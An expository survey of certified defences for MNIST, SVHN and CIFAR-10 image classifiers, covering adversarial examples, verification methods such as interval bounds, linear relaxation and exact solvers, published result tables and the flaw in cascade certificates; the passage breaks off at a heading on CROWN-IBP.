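# Certified defences for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 image classifiers: the progress of verified robustness

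## What does it mean to certify an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one class from a fixed list. A certified defence is a classifier that comes with a proof, made separately for each picture, that changing the pixels by less than a stated amount cannot change the class it returns. Researchers have built such classifiers since about 2017 and have compared them mostly on three collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles).

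The proofs address a weakness discovered in image networks in 2013. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign each one to a chosen wrong class. They found such a change, usually too faint to see, for every image and every network they tried, and called the altered images adversarial examples. Ordinary noise is far less harmful. On one small MNIST network, with pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, while adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made the network misclassify every image.

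*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to the largely linear behaviour of networks. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. An attacker who moves each pixel value by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With thousands of pixel values, these negligible shifts add up. Random noise of the same size raises some terms and lowers others, so most of its effect cancels.

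A proof must state exactly which changes to an image it covers, and the field has settled on two measures of their size. The ℓ∞ size of a perturbation is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 size is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. All the images within a given size ε of the original form a ball of radius ε around it. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value by up to 8 on the original 0-to-255 scale. An ℓ2 radius limits the combined size of the changes, which an attacker can spread thinly across the whole image or concentrate in one spot.

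### Why testing by attack was not enough

The obvious way to test a defence is to attack it. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point in the ball and computes the gradient, which describes how the network's loss changes with each pixel value. It takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves back into the ball if the step left it, and repeats, sometimes for thousands of steps. If the class never changes, the ball may contain no adversarial example, or the gradient may have been useless for finding one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that a defence can stop the attack by spoiling the gradients, without removing any of the perturbations that would fool the network.

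*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven owed their apparent strength to bad gradients. Some passed the image through a step with no usable derivative. To attack these, the researchers ran the step normally but computed the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. Other defences randomised the image, so the researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws. The attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031 (about eight grey levels), four of the defences on their own kept between 0% and 9% accuracy, while adversarial training, which trains a network on PGD examples, kept 47%. The study left out two defences with provable guarantees.

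Evaluations then improved, but new defences kept failing. By 2020 nearly every new defence was published with an adaptive attack, meaning one that its own authors had designed specifically against it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, selected thirteen recent defences from three major conferences and got past all of them with well-known tools. Most of the defences turned out to add no robustness. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective. They also had language-model agents try to break 51 published implementations, and the best agent broke 21%. In the conference version, from the same year, an ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real-world defences. Agents can now do some of the work of breaking weak defences that used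 to require an expert.

Standard attack suites have improved testing. AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of complementary attacks that needs no tuning, is now widely used, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that its introduction sharply lowered the robustness figures of many defences that had looked reliable. But Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single attack strategy would have beaten all thirteen of their cases, which is a reason to doubt any fixed suite. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) still found tests with mismatched models, unchecked attack code and uneven computing budgets. The underlying problem, as Athalye and colleagues pointed out, is that an attacker has to show only one way through a defence, whereas the defender has to show that there is none. A proof can show this, but testing cannot, however extensive it is.

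### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy

Three figures describe a defended classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that it classifies correctly. Attacked accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after the strongest attack anyone has tried. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier, a program that tries to prove robustness, has proved robust at the stated radius. Ideally, we would know a fourth figure, the true robust accuracy, which is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within that radius.

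Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly. An attack changes the network's prediction on 25 of these, which shows that they are not robust, and a verifier proves that 48 of the remaining 55 are. Clean accuracy is then 80%, attacked accuracy 55% and certified accuracy 48%. The robustness of the other seven images is unknown, so the true robust accuracy lies between 48% and 55%. Certified accuracy is always a lower bound on true robust accuracy and attacked accuracy an upper bound, provided that both refer to the same network, images and radius. If attacked accuracy were below certified accuracy, the verifier would have a bug.

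Terminology varies between papers, and "robust accuracy" can mislead because it has more than one meaning. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, it means accuracy under a PGD attack, which is an upper bound. In *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), it means the share of images that an incomplete verifier can prove robust, which is a lower bound. Attack papers often report an attack success rate instead, which, as *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) explains, counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. In the invented example, the attack success rate would be 25 out of 80, or 31%, while accuracy under attack would be 55%.

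Even an exact certified accuracy describes only the test images. A certified accuracy of 40% on 10,000 images has a standard error of about half a percentage point as an estimate for new images of the same kind, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between two methods may not hold on new images.

A certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in certificates, that if the model is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Certified accuracy therefore counts an image only if its prediction is both certified and correct. A program that answers "cat" for every image is provably robust at every radius, but its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be 10%, because a tenth of the test images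 are cats.

Brau and colleagues add that being robust and being certifiable are independent properties. A network may be very hard to fool even though there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify, because a simple formula gives the distance from any image to the decision boundary, but it may still be easy to fool if that distance is tiny.

### What a verifier computes

A classifier gives every class a score and returns the class with the highest one. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Li, Xie and Li (2020) state verification as a minimisation problem. For an image of class y and each other class j, the problem is to find the minimum of y's score minus j's score over all points in the ball. If this minimum is above zero for every j, then y has the highest score throughout the ball and the network is robust at that image. A ten-class classifier requires nine such minimisations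 per image.

An attack evaluates the difference at particular points, so the lowest value it finds is at or above this minimum. A verifier usually computes a provable lower bound on the minimum. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. If it is negative, either the network is vulnerable or the bound is too loose.

Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the image robust or establishes that an adversarial example exists. Most complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases until each one is easy to solve, but the number of cases can grow very rapidly with the size of the network. An incomplete verifier stops at one bound and may fail to certify an image that is robust. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that the incomplete method needing the least computation is interval bound propagation (IBP),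 which carries a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the network, layer by layer. Linear relaxation needs more computation and encloses each neuron's response between straight lines. Current practice mixes the methods. For example, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear bounds with branch and bound.

Even a complete verifier runs under a time limit, and any image it can't resolve in time counts as not certified. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as the network, so a low figure may reflect the verifier's limits rather than a lack of robustness in the network. *Cascading Robustness Verification* reports that a network trained to suit one relaxation can lose certified accuracy under another, and that incomplete verifiers fail to certify some images that complete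 ones can.

### One small network, three bounds

The difference between these methods shows up in a network small enough to check by hand. Its only ingredient is the ReLU, the commonest building block of these networks, which passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Let a be any number from −2 to 2, and let

y = ReLU(a) − ReLU(a − 1).

When a is below 0, both terms are zero, so y is 0. Between 0 and 1, y equals a, and from 1 upwards it stays at 1. So the true minimum is 0. A network with thousands of neurons can't be inspected this way, so a verifier has to work out the minimum from bounds.

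Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately. ReLU(a) lies between 0 and 2. Since a − 1 lies between −3 and 1, ReLU(a − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The lowest difference is therefore 0 − 1, which proves that y is at least −1. This bound is valid but far too pessimistic, because it does not account for both terms depending on the same a. The first term is 0 only when a is at most 0, and the second is 1 only when a is 2, so these two values cannot occur together.

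Linear relaxation remembers it. To bound y from below, the verifier needs a line under ReLU(a) and a line above ReLU(a − 1). For the upper line, join the two ends of the curve. It is 0 at a = −2 and 1 at a = 2, which gives (a + 2)/4. For the lower line, any multiple sa with a slope s between 0 and 1 stays under ReLU(a). Subtracting,

y ≥ sa − (a + 2)/4 = (s − 1/4)a − 1/2.

With s = 1/4, the term in a vanishes and the bound is −0.5 everywhere. No other slope gives a better bound, because the expression equals −0.5 at a = 0 for every s. The bound falls to −1 with s = 0, which is no better than the interval bound, and to −2 with s = 1. Modern verifiers tune such slopes.

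Branch and bound splits the range at a = 0. On the left half, from −2 to 0, both ReLUs are off and y is 0. On the right half, from 0 to 2, the first ReLU is on and equals a. The second could still be on or off, but its input now runs only from −1 to 1, so its linear upper bound drops to a/2. Hence y ≥ a − a/2 = a/2, which is never negative on this half. The lower bound is therefore 0 on both halves, which is the exact minimum of y. One split is enough here only because the bounds are linear. Plain interval bounds on the right half would give −1 again and require a further split at a = 1.

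Suppose the gap between the correct class and its nearest rival is y + 0.25. This gap is always positive, so the network is robust. Intervals give a lower bound of only −0.75 and linear relaxation only −0.25, so neither can certify it. Splitting proves a lower bound of 0.25, which is enough. If the gap were y + 0.75, linear relaxation would also succeed, and at y + 1.25 even intervals would be enough. Certified accuracy can therefore be raised by using a tighter verifier or by training a network with margins large enough for a looser verifier to certify. Certified training takes the second approach by building the bound into training.

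All three of these bounds are deterministic, so the conclusion is certain unless the software or its arithmetic has errors. Other certificates, such as those from randomized smoothing, hold with a probability chosen in advance. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Li and colleagues give 99.9% as a typical level, which means that a non-robust image has at most a one in a thousand chance of being certified by mistake. The expected number of such mistakes over a test set of 10,000 images is at most ten, which is small compared with most differences between methods. Good tables still list deterministic and probabilistic results separately because they are different kinds of claim.

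### The three datasets and their radii

| Dataset | Image | Values per image | Training images | Test images | Usual radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 60,000 | 10,000 | ℓ∞: 0.1 and 0.3 |
| SVHN | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 73,257 | 26,032 | ℓ∞: 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 50,000 | 10,000 | ℓ∞: 2/255 and 8/255; ℓ2: 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 |

Each dataset has ten classes. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes MNIST as centred images of digits written by American census employees and high-school students. An ordinary undefended network classifies over 99% of them correctly. The first 5,000 test images come from a cleaner source and are easier than the rest, so if a verifier is too slow for the whole test set, running it on only the first thousand images would overstate its performance.

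SVHN also contains digits, but they come from photographs. In *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Netzer, Wang and colleagues cropped them from house-number signs in Google Street View, so the images include blur, odd fonts and uneven light. They put human accuracy at 98% and supply another 531,131 somewhat easier digits as optional training data. *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, by Krizhevsky, documents six classes of animal and four of vehicle, with exactly 1,000 test images per class. Athalye and colleagues trained a standard undefended network to 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

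The radii are set by convention and vary widely between datasets. A radius of 0.3 on MNIST is a change of more than 76 grey levels, 0.01 on SVHN is about two and a half, and the two CIFAR-10 radii are two and eight. A certified accuracy cannot be interpreted without its radius, and figures from different datasets cannot be compared directly.

### Comparing ℓ∞ with ℓ2

Figures for the two norms on the same dataset are partly comparable. If an image has d pixel values and each changes by at most ε, the squares of the changes add up to at most dε², so the Euclidean length is at most ε√d. A certificate for an ℓ2 radius r therefore covers every ℓ∞ perturbation up to r/√d. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4, so covering an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of about 0.43, and covering 8/255 takes about 1.74.

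The usual ℓ2 radii look small when converted to ℓ∞ changes. The smallest, 36/255 (0.14), covers an ℓ∞ change of about two thirds of one grey level. The largest, 108/255 (0.42), covers 1.95 grey levels, just short of the easier ℓ∞ setting of 2/255. Certified accuracy at ℓ2 108/255 is therefore very nearly a lower bound for the same network at ℓ∞ 2/255, but all the usual ℓ2 radii fall far short of covering ℓ∞ 8/255.

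Getting an ℓ∞ guarantee through ℓ2, however, requires more robustness than the ℓ∞ guarantee needs. A network with an ℓ2 certificate of 0.43 has to withstand a change of two grey levels in every value, but also a change of 110 levels in a single value, which the ℓ∞ guarantee doesn't require. Converting in the other direction is even less efficient. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 also covers an ℓ2 ball, because no single value can change by more than the length of the whole perturbation, but in general the ball's radius is only 8/255, less than a quarter of the smallest ℓ2 radius in common use.

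## How were the first networks certified, and what did they achieve?

In 2017, programs could prove robustness only for very small neural networks. Exact methods could take several hours per image on networks of a few hundred neurons, which was far too slow for use during training. Two groups, working at about the same time, instead chose an approximate proof that was quick to compute and trained a network on which that proof would succeed. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, built their proof on linear programming. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, used semidefinite programming.

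Papers from this period report errors instead of accuracies. A robust error bound of 5.82% means the method failed to certify 5.82% of the test images as both correct and robust, so the certified accuracy is 94.18%.

### The convex outer polytope

Wong and Kolter define the adversarial polytope as the set of all score vectors that a network can produce when an attacker moves an image anywhere within its ball. For a network with several layers, this set is non-convex, and finding the point in it that most favours a rival class is intractable. They therefore enclose the polytope in a larger convex set that is easier to search. If no rival class scores highest anywhere in the larger set, no attack within the ball can make one score highest.

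They build the enclosure neuron by neuron. Suppose a neuron's input a always lies between l and u. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is always on or always off and needs no approximation. Only an unstable neuron, whose range straddles zero, does. For such a neuron Wong and Kolter use linear relaxation, with straight lines that form a triangle around the bent curve. The output z must satisfy

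z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, and z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

Every constraint is now linear, so finding the smallest margin over one rival class is a linear program, for which reliable solvers exist. But the program has a variable for every neuron, and training would have to solve one such program for each rival class of each image at each step.

Duality removes most of this work. Every linear program has a companion problem, its dual, and any admissible solution of the dual gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum, even if it is not the best solution. Wong and Kolter showed that the dual of their program is almost the same as the backward pass that computes gradients in ordinary training. It starts at the output with a weight of 1 on the correct class and −1 on the rival, and carries these weights back through the layers. A neuron that is always on passes its weight through, and one that is always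 off sets it to zero. An unstable neuron multiplies it by u/(u − l), a number between 0 and 1. (For positive weights any factor between 0 and 1 would be valid, but this choice keeps the whole pass linear.) If the weights that arrive at the pixels x are w, then

margin ≥ w·x + b − ε‖w‖₁ − Σ |l| max(−v, 0).

Here b is the total contribution of the biases, and the sum runs over the unstable neurons, where v is the weight after multiplication. The first two terms are the margin that a linear classifier with weights w would have on this image. The third, ε times the sum of the absolute weights, is the most that an ℓ∞ attacker could reduce that margin. The last term is the amount by which the triangles lower the bound.

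The small network from the earlier example, y = ReLU(a) − ReLU(a − 1) with a between −2 and 2, shows how much the shortcut loosens the bound. The "image" is the single number a, centred on 0, and ε is 2. The first neuron's input runs from −2 to 2, so its factor is 1/2. The second's runs from −3 to 1, so its factor is 1/4. The output weights 1 and −1 become 1/2 and −1/4, which makes w equal to 1/4, and the second neuron's bias of −1 makes b equal to 1/4. The bound is 1/4 − 2/4 − 3/4 = −1. Solving the linear program in full would give −0.5, and the true minimum is 0. Here the backward pass does no better than interval arithmetic, but it takes little computation, and training can change the network until the bound is good enough.

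The method also needs l and u for every neuron. It finds them by applying the same bound layer by layer, which takes an extra pass for every input value and every unstable neuron. Plain interval arithmetic would need less computation, but its bounds were extremely loose on the random networks that Wong and Kolter tried. For one output whose true range was 1.81 to 1.85, it gave a range from −11.68 to 13.47. They concluded that such bounds were of little use for robust classification, but interval bound propagation soon overturned that conclusion.

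Every step of the calculation is differentiable, so Wong and Kolter could put the worst-case margins into the usual loss function and use gradient descent to minimise an upper bound on the loss under any attack. Some MNIST runs failed to converge when they used the full radius of 0.1 from the start, but succeeded when they began at 0.05 and raised it gradually over the first half of training. The resulting networks had sparse filters and few unstable neurons, and their quickly computed bounds were very close to the exact solution of the linear program.

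The table gives their results for a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Clean error | Error under PGD | Robust error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | certified | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | certified | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

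The SVHN figures in the paper's text differ from those in its results table. The table has the figures above, while the text gives a bound of 42.09% and a PGD error of 34.52%. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) quotes the table's row, so 40.67% is the figure to use. The 42.09% is probably left over from an earlier run.

Certified accuracy was 94.18% on MNIST and 59.33% on SVHN, even though the SVHN radius was ten times smaller. The SVHN network misclassified 16% of clean images even with ordinary training, and Wong and Kolter's training curves suggested that it was too small for the task. The MNIST network took about five hours to train on one graphics card, between a hundred and a thousand times as long as ordinary training.

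### The semidefinite certificate

Raghunathan and colleagues worked with a simpler network with only one hidden layer. A perturbation of size ε cannot raise a wrong class's lead by more than ε times the largest gradient of that lead anywhere within ε of the image. The size of a gradient here is the sum of its absolute entries. With one hidden layer, the gradient depends on the image only through which ReLUs are on. The method allows each ReLU any setting between off and on, including combinations that no real image could produce.

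The remaining problem is to choose these settings, and a sign for every pixel, to make the gradient as large as possible. It resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a network of points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Raghunathan and colleagues adapted a good approximation to MAXCUT that Goemans and Williamson had published in 1995. They collect the unknowns in a vector y. The quantity to maximise depends only on the products of pairs of entries, which form the matrix yyᵀ. Replacing yyᵀ with any matrix that has no negative eigenvalues and no diagonal entry above 1 turns the problem into a semidefinite program, which is convex. Evaluating its dual takes little more than computing the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, so training can include the dual as a penalty.

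The penalty depends on the weights and not on the image, so one calculation for each of the 45 pairs of classes covers the whole test set. The drawback is that the certificate bounds the gradient over every possible input, including those that look nothing like a digit.

On MNIST at radius 0.1, a network with 500 hidden neurons had a clean error of 4.2%, a PGD error of 15% and a robust error bound of 35%. Wong and Kolter's bound was 5.82%, but much of the difference comes from their use of a convolutional network. When they trained a network with the same single hidden layer, their bound was 26%.

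Raghunathan and colleagues also tried each certificate on the other group's network, and neither guaranteed much robustness in a network that had not been trained for it. The linear certificate's upper bound on the semidefinite network's error under attack was 99%, and the semidefinite certificate's bound for the linear network was 93%, although PGD fooled these networks on only 15% and 22% of images, respectively.

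Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) removed part of this problem with a better relaxation in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. They rewrote the rule z = max(a, 0) as z(z − a) = 0, with z ≥ a and z ≥ 0. Relaxing the products of all the neurons together preserves some of the dependence between them, and the method works at any depth. On a sample of 1,000 test images, it lowered the error bound for the earlier semidefinite network from 35% to 20%. PGD attacks had already reached 15% error, so most of the original gap between attack and proof came from the loose certificate.

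The new relaxation also gave a bound of 18% for a four-layer network trained only against PGD, for which the linear bound was 100%. But it took about 25 minutes per image, and the researchers did not use it in training. Zhang (2020) later proved in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* that the certificate is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions, and explained why it is usually conservative for several.

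### Random projections, residual networks and CIFAR-10

The linear method was the one that was extended to larger networks. At first, the computation needed for its bound rose with the square of the number of neurons, which ruled out large networks. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) made the computation grow in proportion to the number of neurons by using random estimates of the terms that took the most computation.

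The largest computation is the sum of absolute weights ‖w‖₁, which the method needs for every neuron it bounds. If the entries of w are multiplied by independent random numbers from a standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, the sum of the products also follows a Cauchy distribution, and its median absolute value is exactly ‖w‖₁. The median absolute value of a few dozen such sums is therefore a good estimate. The program can compute these sums by sending a few dozen random vectors through the network, instead of one vector for every input value.

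Wong and colleagues mostly used 50 random vectors. On MNIST ten were enough, and with ten a pass through the training data took less than a minute. The estimate only guides training. Afterwards the program can compute the bound exactly, so the certificate does not have to depend on chance.

They also derived a separate dual for each type of layer, so a program can assemble the dual of almost any architecture. This extended the method to residual networks, in which shortcuts carry a layer's output past the layers that follow it. Their largest CIFAR-10 network had 107,496 hidden neurons.

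Wong and colleagues' last addition was a cascade of networks. Training on the bound penalises large weights so heavily that many become zero, which leaves much of the network's capacity unused. They therefore trained a second network only on the images that the first could not certify, a third on those that remained, and so on. At test time, the cascade uses the prediction of the first network in the sequence that can certify its own prediction.

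| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean error, single | Robust error bound, single | Robust error claimed, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 1.37% | 4.99% | 3.13% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | large | 1.08% | 3.67% | 3.42% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | small | 14.87% | 43.10% | 33.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small | 38.91% | 52.75% | 39.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | large | 31.28% | 46.59% | 38.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | residual | 31.72% | 46.11% | 36.41% |
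| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | small | 72.24% | 79.25% | 71.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | large | 80.56% | 83.43% | 79.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | residual | 71.33% | 78.22% | 70.95% |

The best earlier robust error bound on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 80%, so even the single networks were a large advance. At 8/255, however, the best single network classified fewer than 29% of clean images correctly and had a certified accuracy of only 21.78%, about twice the 10% that always giving the same answer would score. The large network did worse than the small one, which fits the diagnosis that the penalty was wasting capacity. For ℓ2 perturbations of up to 36/255, the best single network had a robust error bound of 48.04%.

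### Why the cascade certificates are invalid

The paper's headline results, 3.1% on MNIST and 36.4% on CIFAR-10, were both for cascades. Four years later, *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proved that a cascade's certificate can be false even when every network in it has a valid certificate.

Suppose the first network predicts "dog" for an image but cannot certify it, while the second certifies "cat". The cascade returns "cat" and reports the image as certified. At another point within the ball, the first network may certify "dog", and the cascade then returns "dog" because that network comes first. Each certificate is correct for its own network, but neither covers the switch between networks.

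Mangal and colleagues built an attack that searches for such switches and ran it on the cascades that Wong and colleagues had released. On MNIST at 0.1, one cascade had a claimed certified accuracy of 96.33%, but the attack reduced its accuracy to 11.17%. The drops on CIFAR-10 were smaller: the cascade of large networks fell from a claimed 64.87% to 58.15% at 2/255, and the cascade of small networks fell from a claimed 28.32% to 23.79% at 8/255.

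The paper's introduction states that a cascade's accuracy under this attack is almost always lower than the certified accuracy of its best single member, but in its results table this is true of only seven of the fifteen cascades, all of them on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 cascades may be more robust than their members, but no valid proof supports the claim. The certificate of the residual cascade behind the 36.4% figure has the same flaw, though the attack did not cover that cascade because the public release contained only one of its networks.

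The table's cascade results are therefore invalid, but its single-network results stand. On CIFAR-10, the best valid error bound fell from 80% to 46.1% at 2/255 and was 78.2% at 8/255. Mangal and colleagues also proved that a voting scheme can combine networks safely. The scheme certifies a class only if the certified votes for that class outnumber all the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any one rival. They found it hard to gain certified accuracy this way on real datasets.

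### How much of the gap came from loose bounds?

On MNIST at radius 0.1, PGD fooled Wong and Kolter's network on 4.11% of images, and their bound guaranteed that no attack within that radius could fool it on more than 5.82%. Exact verification could show which figure was closer to the true error rate, and *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) made it fast enough to try.

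Their method gives each unstable neuron a switch s, which must be either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and adds the constraints

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ us, and z ≤ a − l(1 − s).

With s = 0 these constraints force z to be 0, and with s = 1 they force z to equal a, so they describe the ReLU exactly. A solver looks for a perturbation within the ball that gives a wrong class a higher score than the correct one, or for a proof that none exists. If s could take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints would describe Wong and Kolter's triangle, so the two methods differ only in whether s must be a whole number.

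In the worst case, the search time doubles with every switch. Tjeng and colleagues kept the number of switches low by first proving that most neurons could not change state within the ball. They tried interval arithmetic first and used slower, tighter bounds only for neurons that were still unresolved. Of the 4,804 neurons in Wong and Kolter's MNIST network, only about 121 per image remained unresolved, and verification took 3.5 seconds per image. The same architecture trained against PGD had about 546 such neurons and took 136 seconds. The solver also ran out of time on some images, so that network's true error is known only to lie between 4.21% and 7.21%. It may have been as robust as the certified network, but its robustness was much harder to prove.

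The table compares the exact results with the attack and with the original linear bound. A range means the solver reached its 20-minute limit on some images. The last column shows how much of the gap between attack and proof comes from the looseness of the linear bound. The rest comes from adversarial examples the attack missed.

| Network | Radius | PGD error | Exact error | Linear bound | Share due to loose bound |
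|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% | 84% |
| MNIST, small | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% | 86% |
| MNIST, small | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% | 75% |
| MNIST, small | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10, small | 2/255 | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 53.59% | 63–70% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 8/255 | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 78.52% | 46–62% |

On MNIST, the loose bound caused most of the gap, but PGD also missed more adversarial examples as the radius grew. At a radius of 0.4, PGD overstated the network's robust accuracy by almost ten percentage points, even though the network was not designed to obstruct the attack.

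Exact verification also improved the MNIST record without changing any weights. For a larger network at a perturbation radius of 0.3, it cut the upper bound on error under attack from 41.98% to 24.19%, raising certified accuracy to 75.81%. At a radius of 0.1, the larger network reached a certified accuracy of 97.26%.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, exact verification lowered the residual network's error bound by less than one point. The network already misclassified 72.93% of clean images, so further progress had to come from training. Before the end of 2018, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* reported that training with plain intervals had lowered the bound at this radius to 67.96%.

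## Why did the loosest bounds train the best networks?

In 2017, interval bounds looked useless for certification because Wong and Kolter had found them extremely loose on random networks. Within a year, networks trained on these bounds outperformed networks trained on much tighter ones at most of the standard radii, with the widest gap at the large radii.

### Training with intervals

In 2018, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev were the first to train a network on interval bounds, with a system called DiffAI (differentiable abstract interpretation). Abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, encloses a set of inputs in a simple shape and runs the program on the shape. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2020) describes two shapes that DiffAI can use. A box holds a separate interval for each neuron. A hybrid zonotope also holds error terms that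 several neurons share, so that when the network subtracts one neuron from another, the shared part of the uncertainty cancels. Training with boxes is now known as interval bound propagation, or IBP.

Gowal and colleagues made the method competitive later that year in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. Their program stores each interval as a centre and a radius. A linear layer with weights W and biases b updates them by

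new centre = W · centre + b,  new radius = |W| · radius,

where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so the program simply applies it to both ends of the interval. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) still uses the same update.

If a neuron computes 2p − 3q + 1 from two pixels p and q, each with value 0.5 and able to change by up to ε = 0.1, its range has centre 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5 and radius 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The neuron therefore lies between 0 and 1, and this range is exact. The bounds become loose in the next layer, because interval arithmetic ignores that the layer's inputs depend on the same pixels.

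At the output, Gowal and colleagues avoid some of this looseness by merging the last linear layer with the comparison between classes. The program subtracts one class's weights from the other's and bounds the difference directly. It then assembles a set of worst-case scores, in which the correct class does as badly as the bounds allow and every rival does as well as they allow. No single attack may be able to produce all these scores at once, but the loss computed from them is at least as high as the loss under any attack. The training loss is

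κ · (loss on the clean image) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case scores),

with κ falling from 1 to 0.5, or sometimes to 0, during training.

The radius also has to rise gradually. On CIFAR-10 it stayed at zero for the first 5,000 training steps and then grew over the next 50,000. When Gowal and colleagues skipped the gradual increase on MNIST at radius 0.4, no network exceeded 11.35% accuracy, which is what a program gets by answering "1" for every digit.

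IBP bounds take about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with training on PGD attacks, and two minutes with the randomised linear-programming method of Wong and colleagues. Gowal and colleagues could therefore train a network with 230,000 hidden neurons, which was too large for the linear-programming method.

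The next table compares IBP with their own runs of that method. A complete verifier with a time limit checked both, so neither method had the advantage of being judged by its own bound.

| Dataset and radius | Clean, linear programming | Certified, linear programming | Clean, IBP | Certified, IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.92% | 96.99% | 98.94% | 97.77% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 86.48% | 73.08% | 98.34% | 91.95% |
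| SVHN, 0.01 | 81.90% | 62.04% | 85.18% | 62.40% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 63.99% | 50.04% | 70.16% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 28.97% | 20.79% | 49.49% | 32.04% |

IBP's lead is large at large radii and shrinks or disappears at small ones. On SVHN, its verified error of 37.60% is only 0.36 points better than the linear-programming result, and Dvijotham and colleagues had already reached 37.56% by training a second network to find good dual solutions. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the two methods tie in this table, and a residual network that Wong and colleagues had published had a lower verified error than either, at 53.89%. Part of IBP's lead elsewhere comes from its larger network, though Gowal and colleagues found that IBP also did better at equal network sizes everywhere except at 2/255.

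The run that reached the record 32.04% combined interval bounds with an extra loss term computed on PGD attacks. Without that term, certified accuracy was 27.09%, still well above the linear-programming result. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) report this in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, having obtained the information directly from Gowal's group.

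### A tighter start: CROWN-IBP

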